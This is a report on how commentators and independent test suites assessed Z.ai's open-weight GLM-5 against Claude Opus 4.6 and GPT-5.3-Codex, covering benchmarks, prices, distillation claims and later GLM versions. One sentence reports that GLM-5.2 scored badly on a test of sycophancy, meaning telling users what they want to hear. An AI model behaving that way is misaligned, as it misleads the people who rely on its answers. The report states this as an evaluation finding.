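# How Western commentators and independent evaluators judged GLM-5

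## GLM-5 and the models it was compared with

GLM-5 is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 11 February 2026. It reads and writes text, including code, and Z.ai built it mainly for agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps instead of giving one answer. On 5 February, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had released new coding models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex respectively. Western commentators and testers therefore wanted to know how close GLM-5 came to those two models, and how safely it behaved.

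Z.ai is the international brand of Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The company spun out of Tsinghua University and took its new English name in 2025, according to Willison (2026) in *9 posts tagged “glm”*, programmer Simon Willison's notes on GLM releases. Its shares trade in Hong Kong. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, five times the figure a year earlier, as 可 (2026) reported in *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Most of that money came from selling access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's program send prompts to a model and receive the answers.

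GLM-5 is an open-weight model. Z.ai has published its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Willison noted that the files take up 1.51 terabytes, about twice as much as those of its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Z.ai released them under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and altered copies with almost no conditions. Outside testers can therefore examine the model on their own machines without Z.ai's permission. Users can also retrain it to stop it refusing requests, and Z.ai cannot recall copies already downloaded.

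Few people have hardware that can hold such a model, but many companies sell access to it. In their technical report, *GLM-5*, Zeng, Lv, Hou and colleagues (2026) thank Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex AI among the services that host the model.

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them, about 5 per cent, for each token (a word or a piece of one). It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts. A router picks eight of them for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The computation per token is therefore close to that of a far smaller model, but the hardware must still hold all 744 billion parameters in memory.

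GLM-5 accepts only text, up to 200,000 tokens at a time, and can write up to 128,000, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, compared with 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. Z.ai then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is trained to favor the responses that score well. For the reasoning problems, Zeng and colleagues kept those that GLM-4.7 mostly failed but that "stronger teacher models", such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could still solve.

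Before the launch, Z.ai had also released the model anonymously as Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Zeng and colleagues present this as a test free of prejudice about Chinese models. But by their own preliminary count, 45 per cent of users guessed that it was GLM-5, so the test was much less blind than they suggest. Another 25 per cent took it for a new Claude model, 20 per cent for a DeepSeek model and 10 per cent for Grok.

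### The two models of 5 February

Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 from the first day on its own website, through its API and on all the major cloud platforms, with a context of up to a million tokens in beta. Access to GPT-5.3-Codex was more restricted. Customers on paid ChatGPT plans could use it in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, which runs as an app, on the command line, inside code editors and on the web. API access would follow "soon", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). OpenAI delayed it for security reasons, having for the first time rated a model as having high capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was holding back full API access because it would let users automate the model at scale.

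OpenAI released the API version on 24 February (*Changelog*, 2026), 13 days after GLM-5 came out. The delay seriously hindered comparisons at GLM-5's launch, because independent test suites send large numbers of prompts through an API under fixed conditions. A tester with a paid account could have used Codex instead, but would then have measured OpenAI's surrounding software along with the model. OpenAI also warned that it might redirect requests that looked risky for cybersecurity to the older GPT-5.2, which would have made security tests in particular harder to interpret.

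The 5 February models were close to each other. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert judged OpenAI's model slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, and Anthropic's easier to use. Lambert had barely looked at the benchmark scores because he believed they no longer helped users much in choosing a model.

### What Z.ai reported

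Z.ai published its own results in the model card *GLM-5* (2026), the page that accompanies the downloadable files. The American models in its table are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3 Pro. All three date from before February 2026. Some of the rows are these (in per cent):

| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
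| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve real issues in Python projects | 77.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in other programming languages | 73.3 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 65.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 56.2 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| CyberGym | Work on real software vulnerabilities | 43.2 | 50.6 | not given | 39.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 86.0 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
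| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from many fields | 50.4 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 45.8 |

Press reports quote GLM-5's score on SWE-bench Verified most often. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks gives a model the code of a public project and a real issue from GitHub, such as a bug report. The model edits the code and succeeds if the project's tests then pass. GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 differ by about 15 tasks. One known weakness of the benchmark is that it covers only Python, as OpenAI pointed out when it reported a different benchmark for GPT-5.3-Codex. Another is that its tasks have long been public, so a model may have seen the solutions in training.

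GLM-5 trails Opus 4.5 and beats Gemini 3 Pro in the four coding and security rows, but Google's and OpenAI's models are both well ahead of it on science questions. Z.ai also cited Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation in which GLM-5 finished with $4,432 and Opus 4.5 with $4,967. The card and the technical report cover the model's abilities but include no safety test results.

GLM-5 leads by about five points or more in the row for Humanity's Last Exam, but the models did not all answer the same questions. Z.ai gave GLM-5 only the text questions, which is understandable because it cannot read images, while the scores for the three American models come from the full set. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-5's score rose from 56.2 to 60.7 after Z.ai corrected some ambiguous instructions in the test. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GLM-5 then does better than Opus 4.5, but the 59.3 for Opus 4.5 comes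 from the uncorrected version, and they give no corrected score for it.

GLM-5's results on Z.ai's in-house suite, CC-Bench-V2, are more revealing and less flattering. In one part of the suite, the models built small web applications, and an automated judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with control of a browser) clicked through each one and checked it against a list of requirements. To test the judge's reliability, Zeng and colleagues had human experts score 130 of the same items, and the experts agreed with the judge on 94 per cent. GLM-5 met a similar share of individual requirements to Opus 4.5, with 77.1 per cent against 74.3 in applications written with the Vue framework and 76.3 against 82.2 in plain HTML. It fell clearly behind in the share of applications that met every requirement, with 32.7 per cent against 46.9 in Vue and 38.9 against 52.2 in HTML.

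GLM-5 also trailed on a chain of programming tasks, each building on the code from the one before, scoring 52.3 per cent against 61.6. Zeng and colleagues explain that a poor edit early in a chain can break the tests of later tasks. Because Z.ai markets GLM-5 for long jobs like these, this weakness matters more than a difference of a point or two on SWE-bench Verified.

### The missing comparison

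None of these comparisons includes the models released on 5 February. Six days may have been too little time to add them to the model card, and Z.ai could not have run GPT-5.3-Codex through an API. The technical report came later and includes a score dated 15 February, but its main table still has the same three American models.

VentureBeat (2026), summarising Z.ai's materials for business readers, wrote that GLM-5's score of 77.8 on SWE-bench Verified was approaching the 80.9 of Claude Opus 4.6, but the 80.9 belongs to Opus 4.5. A reader of the article would conclude that Z.ai had compared GLM-5 with Anthropic's newest model and come within about three points of it, when Z.ai had published no such result.

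The technical report contains one comparison with Opus 4.6, in a separate table that Zeng and colleagues took from SWE-rebench, an outside leaderboard that continually adds new GitHub issues so that models are unlikely to have seen the answers. On the January 2026 tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 52.9 per cent and GLM-5 42.1 per cent, each with a standard error of roughly one point. Opus 4.5 resolved 43.8 per cent, nine points fewer than Opus 4.6, so its score is not a reliable substitute for its successor's. GLM-5 scored less than a point above GLM-4.7, although Z.ai had reported a four-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. Zeng and colleagues read the table as evidence that GLM-5 handles new problems well, but it fits at least as well with the view that part of the gain on SWE-bench Verified does not carry over to new problems.

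Z.ai did not publish a comparison between GLM-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The nearest substitute is Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran themselves. heise's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a German news report, gives 77.3 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 65.4 for Opus 4.6, while Z.ai reports 56.2 for GLM-5. These scores are not exactly comparable because each company chose its own software and settings. Such choices can matter a lot. GPT-5.2 scored 54.0 in Z.ai's table and 62.2 in OpenAI's, a difference nearly as large as the gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6. But GLM-5 trails GPT-5.3-Codex by 21 points, and set-up would have to affect scores far more than it did for GPT-5.2 to account for that gap.

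### Prices

GLM-5 had a clear price advantage over Opus 4.6. Z.ai charged $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, or five times as much for input and nearly eight times as much for output. A job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $1.32 on GLM-5 and $7.50 on Opus 4.6 at Anthropic's standard rate. VentureBeat reported larger ratios, about six and ten, because it used the lowest GLM-5 price on OpenRouter, $0.80 and $2.56. These ratios compare prices per token, so the saving on a job would be smaller if GLM-5 needed more tokens or more attempts to finish it. GPT-5.3-Codex was not available through an API when GLM-5 came out, so it had no API price to compare.

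Programmers could also subscribe to Z.ai's coding plans for $27 to $216 a quarter, and its chat website was free, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

### Later versions

Z.ai replaced GLM-5 quickly, and much of the later evidence concerns its successors. Willison dates the release of GLM-5.1, which is the same size, to 7 April 2026. Coding plan subscribers got GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and it became available for download on 16 June, with a context of a million tokens instead of 200,000. GLM-5.3 followed in mid-August, with an emphasis on coding and cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that this time Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model.

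All these versions share one base model. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told investors that the company had finished training it in January 2026 and had already decided to keep using it for more than half a year, according to 可. The improvements in GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 came mainly from post-training, which teaches a base model to carry out tasks and answer requests. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests at that stage too. Safety results and coding test scores for GLM-5.2 are therefore weak evidence about GLM-5.

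GLM-5.4 reached coding-plan subscribers on 23 November 2026. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that it accepts images. Z.ai said it would open the API after a safety assessment and planned to release the weights later, according to *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a notice from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 吕 (2026) reported for the same outlet that management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the base of GLM-5.

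## What commentators wrote

Zvi Mowshowitz writes an AI newsletter that reviews major new models at length, covering both their safety and their abilities. He opened his weekly round-up of 12 February 2026, the day after GLM-5 came out, by saying it was the week of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which he described as substantial upgrades to both leading models. He then listed GLM-5 among other releases, including ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 and a faster, more expensive mode for Claude.

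Mowshowitz's entry on GLM-5 is five sentences long and has fewer than 50 words. He gave the model's size, linked to the weights and introduced Z.ai's benchmark table as the company "showing off". He added that GLM-5 came third behind Claude and Gemini on Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation. He came closest to criticism when he noted that the Claude scores were for version 4.5. He did not say how good he thought the model was, whether he had tried it or whether he considered it safe.

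Mowshowitz gave Opus 4.6 three posts of its own that week. Two covered its system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that Anthropic publishes with a model, and the third covered its benchmarks, abilities and users' reactions. Z.ai had published no safety results for GLM-5, so he had much less to review. A week later, in *AI #156 Part 2*, he listed the releases he still had to cover, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. GLM-5 was not on the list, so he was probably not planning a longer review.

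A reader commented under one of Mowshowitz's newsletters that GLM-5 did not really get near the frontier, "benchmarks be damned". The reader offered no test to support this, and the comment isn't evidence of Mowshowitz's own view. His February coverage shows that he thought the 5 February models mattered more, but not that he had tested GLM-5 and found it weaker.

### Lambert's case that the gap is not closing

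Lambert (2026), who works on the research institute Ai2's Olmo series of open models and calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates, found the excitement about GLM-5 overblown. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, he wrote on 17 February that every four to six months a new open-weight model comes out and people conclude that open models are closer than ever to the best closed ones. GLM-5 was the latest example. He thought the gap had held steady at about six months and would most likely be six to nine months in the future.

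On this account, the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, while the closed labs make new and more valuable tasks possible. Customers who want those newer tasks done, Lambert among them, keep paying for the best model. An open model can therefore make progress and still be as far behind as its predecessor was. GLM-5's launch fits this account well, because Z.ai compared it with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had replaced six days earlier.

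Lambert was puzzled that the gap had not widened, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power and can buy more data. He wondered whether this was because performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. If so, going from one unit of computing power to ten improves performance as much as going from ten to a hundred, and a company with ten times its rival's computing power is only one such step ahead.

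He also thought much of the catching up probably came from open-model developers training their models on the outputs of the strongest closed models they could reach through an API, a practice called distillation. But he expected distillation to matter less as developers came to rely on reinforcement learning. He was discussing open-model developers in general, and offered no evidence that Z.ai had used distillation to train GLM-5.

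Lambert illustrated the debate with a chart of the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He bet that the index misrepresented the frontier and that open models were not really closer than before. An average over many tests can hide a dramatically worse result on one of them. The individual tests also have faults. SWE-bench draws heavily on a single software project, Django, and Terminal-Bench 2.0's crowdsourced tasks make its results a bit noisy. Public benchmarks are also easier to overfit, which means tuning a model to the tests without improving it equally at other work. Lambert cited Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 as a model that had drawn such complaints, but he did not accuse GLM-5 of overfitting.

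Lambert had already set benchmark scores aside when he compared the 5 February models, and here he doubted them as a measure of the gap between open and closed models. If benchmarks cannot show that the gap is closing, they also cannot support his own estimate that it is holding at six months. Lambert admitted that he had no obvious way to improve the index. His estimate is the judgement of someone who follows these models closely, not a measurement, and he did not say that he had used GLM-5.

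Lambert made an exception for coding, which is what Z.ai built GLM-5 for. He expected open models to stay close behind in coding because developers can train on the public code on GitHub and can check a model's code automatically by running it. His general scepticism therefore applies less to GLM-5's programming than to its conversation or writing. However, GLM-5 was still well behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark.

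*DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, from the newsletter Recode China AI, placed the Chinese labs within three months of the top American models, half the gap Lambert gave, and described Opus 4.5 as GLM-5's target. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 79 days before GLM-5 came out, so three months is about right if GLM-5 matched it. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5 was close to Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified but clearly behind it at building complete web applications. The first result fits a gap of under three months, but the second implies a longer one.

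### A drawing, a review and a digest

In *GLM-5*, a note from launch day, Simon Willison tried the model with a prompt he uses on many new models: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, so a text-only model can produce one, but it has to work out where each shape belongs without seeing the result. Willison called the result "a very good pelican on a disappointing bicycle frame", which GLM-5 had drawn as a crooked red triangle.

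One picture from one prompt is weak evidence of whether a model can do a programmer's job, and Willison did not suggest otherwise. He also posted the drawing on a discussion forum popular with programmers, where one commenter objected that a bird without wings hardly deserved praise. Another predicted that companies would start training their models for the pelican test too.

Few early testers of GLM-5 mentioned whether they had used a compressed version, which complicates their reports. Willison used the model through OpenRouter. A participant in the forum warned that some of the hosting companies behind that service compress open models by storing their parameters less precisely, which makes them perform much worse. Another replied that OpenRouter shows how far each company has compressed a model, so a careful user can avoid the problem.

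Maxime Labonne, who works on training at Liquid AI, a developer of small open-weight models, published a mixed review titled *GLM-5*. He called GLM-5 the strongest open-weight model so far for coding and agentic tasks, but noted that Z.ai had not compared it with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Early users had reported strong benchmark results but a "situational awareness" that lagged behind Claude's. Labonne took this to mean that GLM-5 follows instructions well but may be a less thoughtful collaborator. He added that some of Z.ai's figures had "raised eyebrows" and that he wanted more independent testing.

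Labonne's review describes no trial of his own and relies on published scores and early users' comments. He wrote that GLM-5 beat GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified by 77.8 per cent to 75.4, but Z.ai's own table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 80.0, which puts it ahead. He also reported, citing Reuters, that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. He noted that Z.ai had not confirmed this, but his conclusion states the use of Chinese hardware as a fact.

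Latent Space (2026) went further than Labonne and called GLM-5 "Opus-class" in a daily news digest compiled from 12 Reddit forums, 544 Twitter accounts and 24 Discord servers. The digest did not specify which Opus model, a serious omission because Anthropic had replaced one with another six days earlier. It also described GLM-5's scores on Z.ai's in-house coding tests as merely "decent". It supported neither description with its own tests.

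The digest is more useful as a record of that day's arguments. Several posters argued that Chinese labs could offer about 90 per cent of the capability for a fifth to a tenth of the price. GLM-5's prices were roughly in that range compared with Opus 4.6's, but no measurement supported the 90 per cent figure. Z.ai said it was short of computing capacity, which delayed access for subscribers on its cheaper coding plans. Labonne reported that Z.ai had raised the price of those plans by 30 per cent that week.

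### The charge of benchmaxxing

The sharpest criticism of the launch came from the programmers' forum, where one participant called the benchmarks impressive but objected that Z.ai had compared GLM-5 with "last generation models" when it had had time to rerun the tests. The same person added that the comparison hardly mattered, because open-weight models lately came with impressive scores and then did worse than expected in actual use: "There's clearly some benchmaxxing going on." "Benchmaxxing" is slang for tuning a model to score better on benchmarks than it performs in use.

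Another participant found this strangely hostile. They replied that running some 20 benchmarks takes work, that the new models had been out for only five days, and that GPT-5.3-Codex was not available through an API. They added that people who praise closed models often either never use open ones or give them prompts they developed for Claude, then blame the model when the prompts fail.

The reply is right about GPT-5.3-Codex but weaker on Opus 4.6, which had an API from the first day. It also does not answer the main charge, because a fair choice of rivals would not show that GLM-5 is as good in use as it is on tests. The person who replied had used GLM-4.7 but not GLM-5, which they expected to match Opus 4.5 because it was so much larger. The critic did not describe trying GLM-5 either.

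Others supported the charge with a specific example from Z.ai's record. They said GLM-4.7 had beaten Opus 4.5 on some published benchmarks but had not performed at that level in real work. This is a better argument than a general suspicion of open models, though it concerns GLM-5's predecessor. SWE-rebench gives it some support, because little of GLM-5's gain over GLM-4.7 showed up on new problems. However, chance differences between small sets of problems could explain part of that shortfall.

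Participants also suggested why Chinese labs would produce such models. One wrote that American companies can learn from their many users' requests, while Chinese labs have only benchmarks to aim at. Another thought that labs with less computing power have to concentrate on narrow tasks and fill in the rest by distillation. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that either applied to GLM-5.

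A few people there had actually used the model, and they disagreed. One had worked with it for a while in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and said it was a good deal better than GLM-4.7, remembered earlier steps better and was more stable on long tasks. Another found it practically the same as GLM-4.7 and said that, even with a simple prompt, it missed an important detail and went ahead where Claude or OpenAI's Codex would have investigated first. A third reported that GLM-5 could not follow a custom format for calling tools at all, in a private test that had been a good guide to other models. Someone replied that developers train each model on particular formats, so a test with an unfamiliar one may measure the wrong thing. The result would still be relevant to programmers whose own tools use an unusual format.

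The forum discussion also showed that a single question is an unreliable way to judge models, because changing a model's settings can change the result. Participants were sharing a riddle that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. (The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.) One person had tried all the major models and reported that only Gemini 3 Flash and a GLM model, version unstated, got it right, while Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT failed. Others then got the right answer from ChatGPT by using GPT-5.2's reasoning mode.

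### The same writers in June

Four months later, Mowshowitz did write a full review of a GLM model, GLM-5.2. He called it a large step up from GLM-5.1 and probably the strongest open model, and the right choice for users who need an open model for hard problems. He still judged it "substantially behind the absolute frontier". He had read the benchmark results and asked people online for their experiences, but he described no trial of his own.

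Mowshowitz allowed that one could make a case for a lag of four to seven months, under conditions that all favour GLM-5.2. The estimate covers only the core tasks that the model can do, and it counts from public release dates. It leaves out missing features such as image input, the model's weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks, its presumed debt to Claude, and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos class. Counting these would make the gap larger, so the estimate can mislead when quoted without its conditions.

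He also argued that the scores of an open model like this one should be read as a ceiling on its quality, because nearly everything about such a model except speed and price tends to be worse than one would expect from the scores. GLM-5.2 came out on average around Opus 4.7 on the standard benchmarks that a developer might aim at, but it did less well on tests that are harder to target. It was 25th on a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, although several variants of the same rival models were ahead of it, and it scored badly on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. One exception, which surprised him, was Vending-Bench 2, where it had the second-highest score. He concluded that the model seemed "somewhat benchmaxxed, but not excessively".

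The experiences he collected varied as much as those of GLM-5's first users. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard judged GLM-5.2 at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One engineer asked it to set up custom error pages on a server cluster, which Opus 4.8 had failed to do the day before. GLM-5.2 succeeded in two hours for $7.32, helped by finding Claude's failed attempt in the project's history and ruling out that approach. Another user ran informal side-by-side tests against Opus 4.8 and found GLM-5.2 excellent at puzzle-like programming problems but poor at real ones. The writer Gwern tried it on ideas for a comic and got mostly garbage, "as usual for GLM outside coding tasks". This is one of the few comments in the review that refer to earlier GLM models.

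Price was a weaker selling point for GLM-5.2 than it had been for GLM-5. Willison noted strong buzz around GLM-5.2 but cited Artificial Analysis's finding that it used 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Mowshowitz quoted a developer who said Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at medium effort, were both smarter and cheaper. Mowshowitz himself thought the model was awkwardly placed, because other open models do easy work for less and people usually want the best model for hard work.

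Lambert's view changed more. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, he called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model that "feels right" as a general agent in coding software. This time he had used the model, running it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to help prepare course material, and its abilities convinced him at once. His main annoyance was that Claude Code sometimes tried to send images to the model, which cannot read them, and he then had to clear the session and start again. He compared the moment to the release of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that had shown labs with far fewer resources could build reasoning models like OpenAI's.

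His standard was Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. He counted 204 days, or 6.8 months, between the releases of Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2. This agrees with his February estimate and is better founded, because it is based on a level of usefulness he had experienced with both models. It is still one person's sense of when a model became good enough. He was surprised that the gap had not grown, given how quickly the American labs had added computing power.

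These judgements reflect only indirectly on GLM-5. If GLM-5.2 was the first open model to reach Opus 4.5's level as an agent, then GLM-5 had not reached it in February, and "Opus-class" was too generous. But it is less certain that GLM-5.2 was first, because Lambert was partly relying on the earlier models' reputation. He admitted that he was overdue in trying GLM-5.1, and he never reported using GLM-5.

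Mowshowitz's estimate supports a similar conclusion. Counting back four to seven months from GLM-5.2's release on 16 June gives a range from mid-November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 came out, to mid-February 2026, just after Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February. At best, this puts GLM-5.2 level with those last two models, and he would presumably have placed GLM-5, an earlier version, lower. He also wrote that before GLM-5.2 he had come to think the gap was larger than people usually said, and growing. GLM-5 was among the models released while he was forming that opinion, though he did not mention it. Neither he nor Lambert compared GLM-5 directly with GPT-5.3-Codex.

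### Distillation

Mowshowitz wrote that he would be greatly surprised if Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "was not heavily distilled from Claude Opus", meaning trained on Claude's outputs. His evidence was that the model often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a recognisable Claude voice. He thought this was mostly not a result of running the model inside software made for Claude.

The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. The public web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and a model can pick up Claude's name and manner from it even if its developer never deliberately collected Claude's answers. Mowshowitz did not present stronger evidence, such as records of Z.ai querying Claude on a large scale or a close match between the two models' answers to unusual prompts.

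He cared about distillation because it would affect the model's quality. He argued that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but less well on rare ones, so their scores make the gap look smaller than it is. The gap could also grow if American companies stopped giving the public access to their best models, because there would be nothing to distil from.

None of this evidence concerns GLM-5, for which the evidence is thinner and mixed. When Z.ai offered the model anonymously as Pony Alpha, it identified itself as GLM under certain prompts, according to Labonne's *GLM-5*. Some users took it for a new Claude model, which suggests a resemblance in style, but more guessed correctly. Z.ai's technical report mentions "stronger teacher models" only when explaining how Z.ai chose problems of suitable difficulty. This is not an admission of distillation, which would mean training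 GLM-5 on those models' answers.

GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so any distillation from Claude in the base model's training would have affected both. If Z.ai instead added Claude's outputs during the later training that separates the two versions, GLM-5 may have had little or no exposure to them. A model's habit of calling itself Claude could come from either stage.

Style is an uncertain guide in any case. The version that sounded like Claude to Mowshowitz drew its pelican on a cyberpunk bicycle. In November, Willison (2026) compared pelicans drawn by four later GLM models. He found that those from GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 looked radically different from other companies' drawings, and that they began to resemble the ones he gets from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only with GLM-5.3.

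## Scores on independent test suites

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model it covers and chooses the settings itself. Its results avoid two problems with the comparisons at GLM-5's launch, in which each developer had tested its own model in its own way and Z.ai had left out the 5 February models.

### The Intelligence Index

When GLM-5 came out, the firm was using version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which averages ten tests. Four cover practical work: GDPval-AA has office tasks from 44 occupations, τ²-Bench Telecom simulates technical support calls, Terminal-Bench Hard has command-line tasks, and SciCode involves writing programs that solve scientific problems. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam contain expert-level questions, and CritPt contains research-level physics problems. The other three measure how well a model reasons about long documents (AA-LCR), follows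 exact instructions about its output (IFBench), and recalls facts without guessing (AA-Omniscience).

VentureBeat reported that the index gives equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Artificial Analysis had made this version harder because the leading models had come too close to the maximum on older tests. The best models had scored 73 on the previous version and no more than 50 on the new one when it appeared. On CritPt, one of the very hard tests, Opus 4.6 took first place with 13 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026).

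GLM-5 scored 50, eight points more than GLM-4.7. According to Artificial Analysis' launch note, *GLM-5*, it was the first open-weight model to reach 50 on this version. The previous open-weight leader was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Index v4.0 | Output tokens used | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 54 | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 58 million | $2,486 |
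| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 130 million | $2,304 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 110 million | $547 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | not given | not given |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 170 million | not given |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* noted that Artificial Analysis had not finished testing GPT-5.3-Codex when Opus 4.6 took the lead in early February. GPT-5.3-Codex later scored 54. Because Artificial Analysis tested both GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5, their scores can be compared directly, unlike the Terminal-Bench scores that the companies published.

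GLM-5 therefore trailed the two 5 February models by three and four points, at most half its own gain over GLM-4.7. It also drew level with Opus 4.5, which Z.ai had chosen as its main rival. Opus 4.5 had scored 49 at the launch of version 4.0, according to The Decoder. Artificial Analysis said GLM-5's score significantly closed the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, and *GLM-5 Scales Up* concluded that GLM-5 nearly matched the leaders.

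Lambert bet that this index was misrepresenting the frontier, partly because an average can hide a very poor result on one test. GLM-5's results on individual tests partly support his worry, because they vary far more than a gap of three or four points suggests.

GLM-5 scored higher on τ²-Bench Telecom than both models released on 5 February. In this test, the model plays a support agent and has to solve a technical problem with a simulated customer, who must carry out some of the steps. GLM-5 succeeded in 98 per cent of cases. Two catalogues that reproduce Artificial Analysis' data give 92.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 (Design for Online's *Anthropic*) and 86.0 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex (LLMBase's *GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh)*).

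This lead does not mean much. GLM-5 still scored 97 per cent with its reasoning switched off, and another Chinese model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, had already reached 98.2. A test that a model can nearly complete without reasoning is no longer a good measure of which model is best at hard problems. Artificial Analysis replaced it with a banking test in the next version of the index, but until then it raised GLM-5's average.

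GLM-5 came third on the firm's separate Agentic Index, which summarises overall performance on agentic work, with 63 points to Opus 4.6's 69. It placed high mainly because of its strong rating on GDPval-AA, which depends on pairwise comparisons. Its weakest result relative to the 5 February models was in factual knowledge.

### What the run cost

GLM-5's price per token was a fifth of Opus 4.6's for input and about an eighth for output. The difference was smaller in the total cost of running the index, which was $547 for GLM-5 and $2,486 for Opus 4.6, or about four and a half times as much.

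The saving is smaller than the output prices imply because GLM-5 generated nearly twice as many tokens as Opus 4.6. At list prices, its 110 million output tokens account for about $350 of its bill, while those of Opus 4.6 account for $1,450. The rest of each bill implies roughly 200 million input tokens. Artificial Analysis had not yet accounted for the discounts that Anthropic and other companies give on repeated input, so a customer who used them would have paid less, and the ratio between the two bills could have been different.

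GLM-5 used fewer tokens than GLM-4.7, which used about 170 million and scored lower. It still used more than the average for large open-weight models, which was 15 million according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, though many of those models do much less reasoning before they answer.

### Knowledge and abstention

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program drew the questions from authoritative sources, discarded ambiguous ones and checked that the rest were hard by trying them on several companies' models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

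The model gets no search engine or other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, because saying nothing is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

Artificial Analysis computes three figures from these marks. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions the model answers correctly. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions.

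At launch, Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5 scored −1 on the index and GLM-4.7 scored −36. The hallucination rate had fallen by 56 percentage points, from about 90 per cent to 34. These figures are enough to work out what had changed. If *c* is accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the model answers *h*(1 − *c*) of the questions wrongly. The index, also as a fraction, is then

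*I* = *c* − *h*(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = (*I* + *h*) / (1 + *h*).

The share of questions answered correctly, *c*, is (−0.36 + 0.90) / 1.90, or about 28 per cent, for GLM-4.7 and (−0.01 + 0.34) / 1.34, or about 25 per cent, for GLM-5. GLM-5 therefore did slightly worse than its predecessor on this measure, even though it was twice the size. Wrong answers fell from about 64 per cent of all questions to about 26 per cent, while abstentions and a few partial answers rose from about 7 per cent to half.

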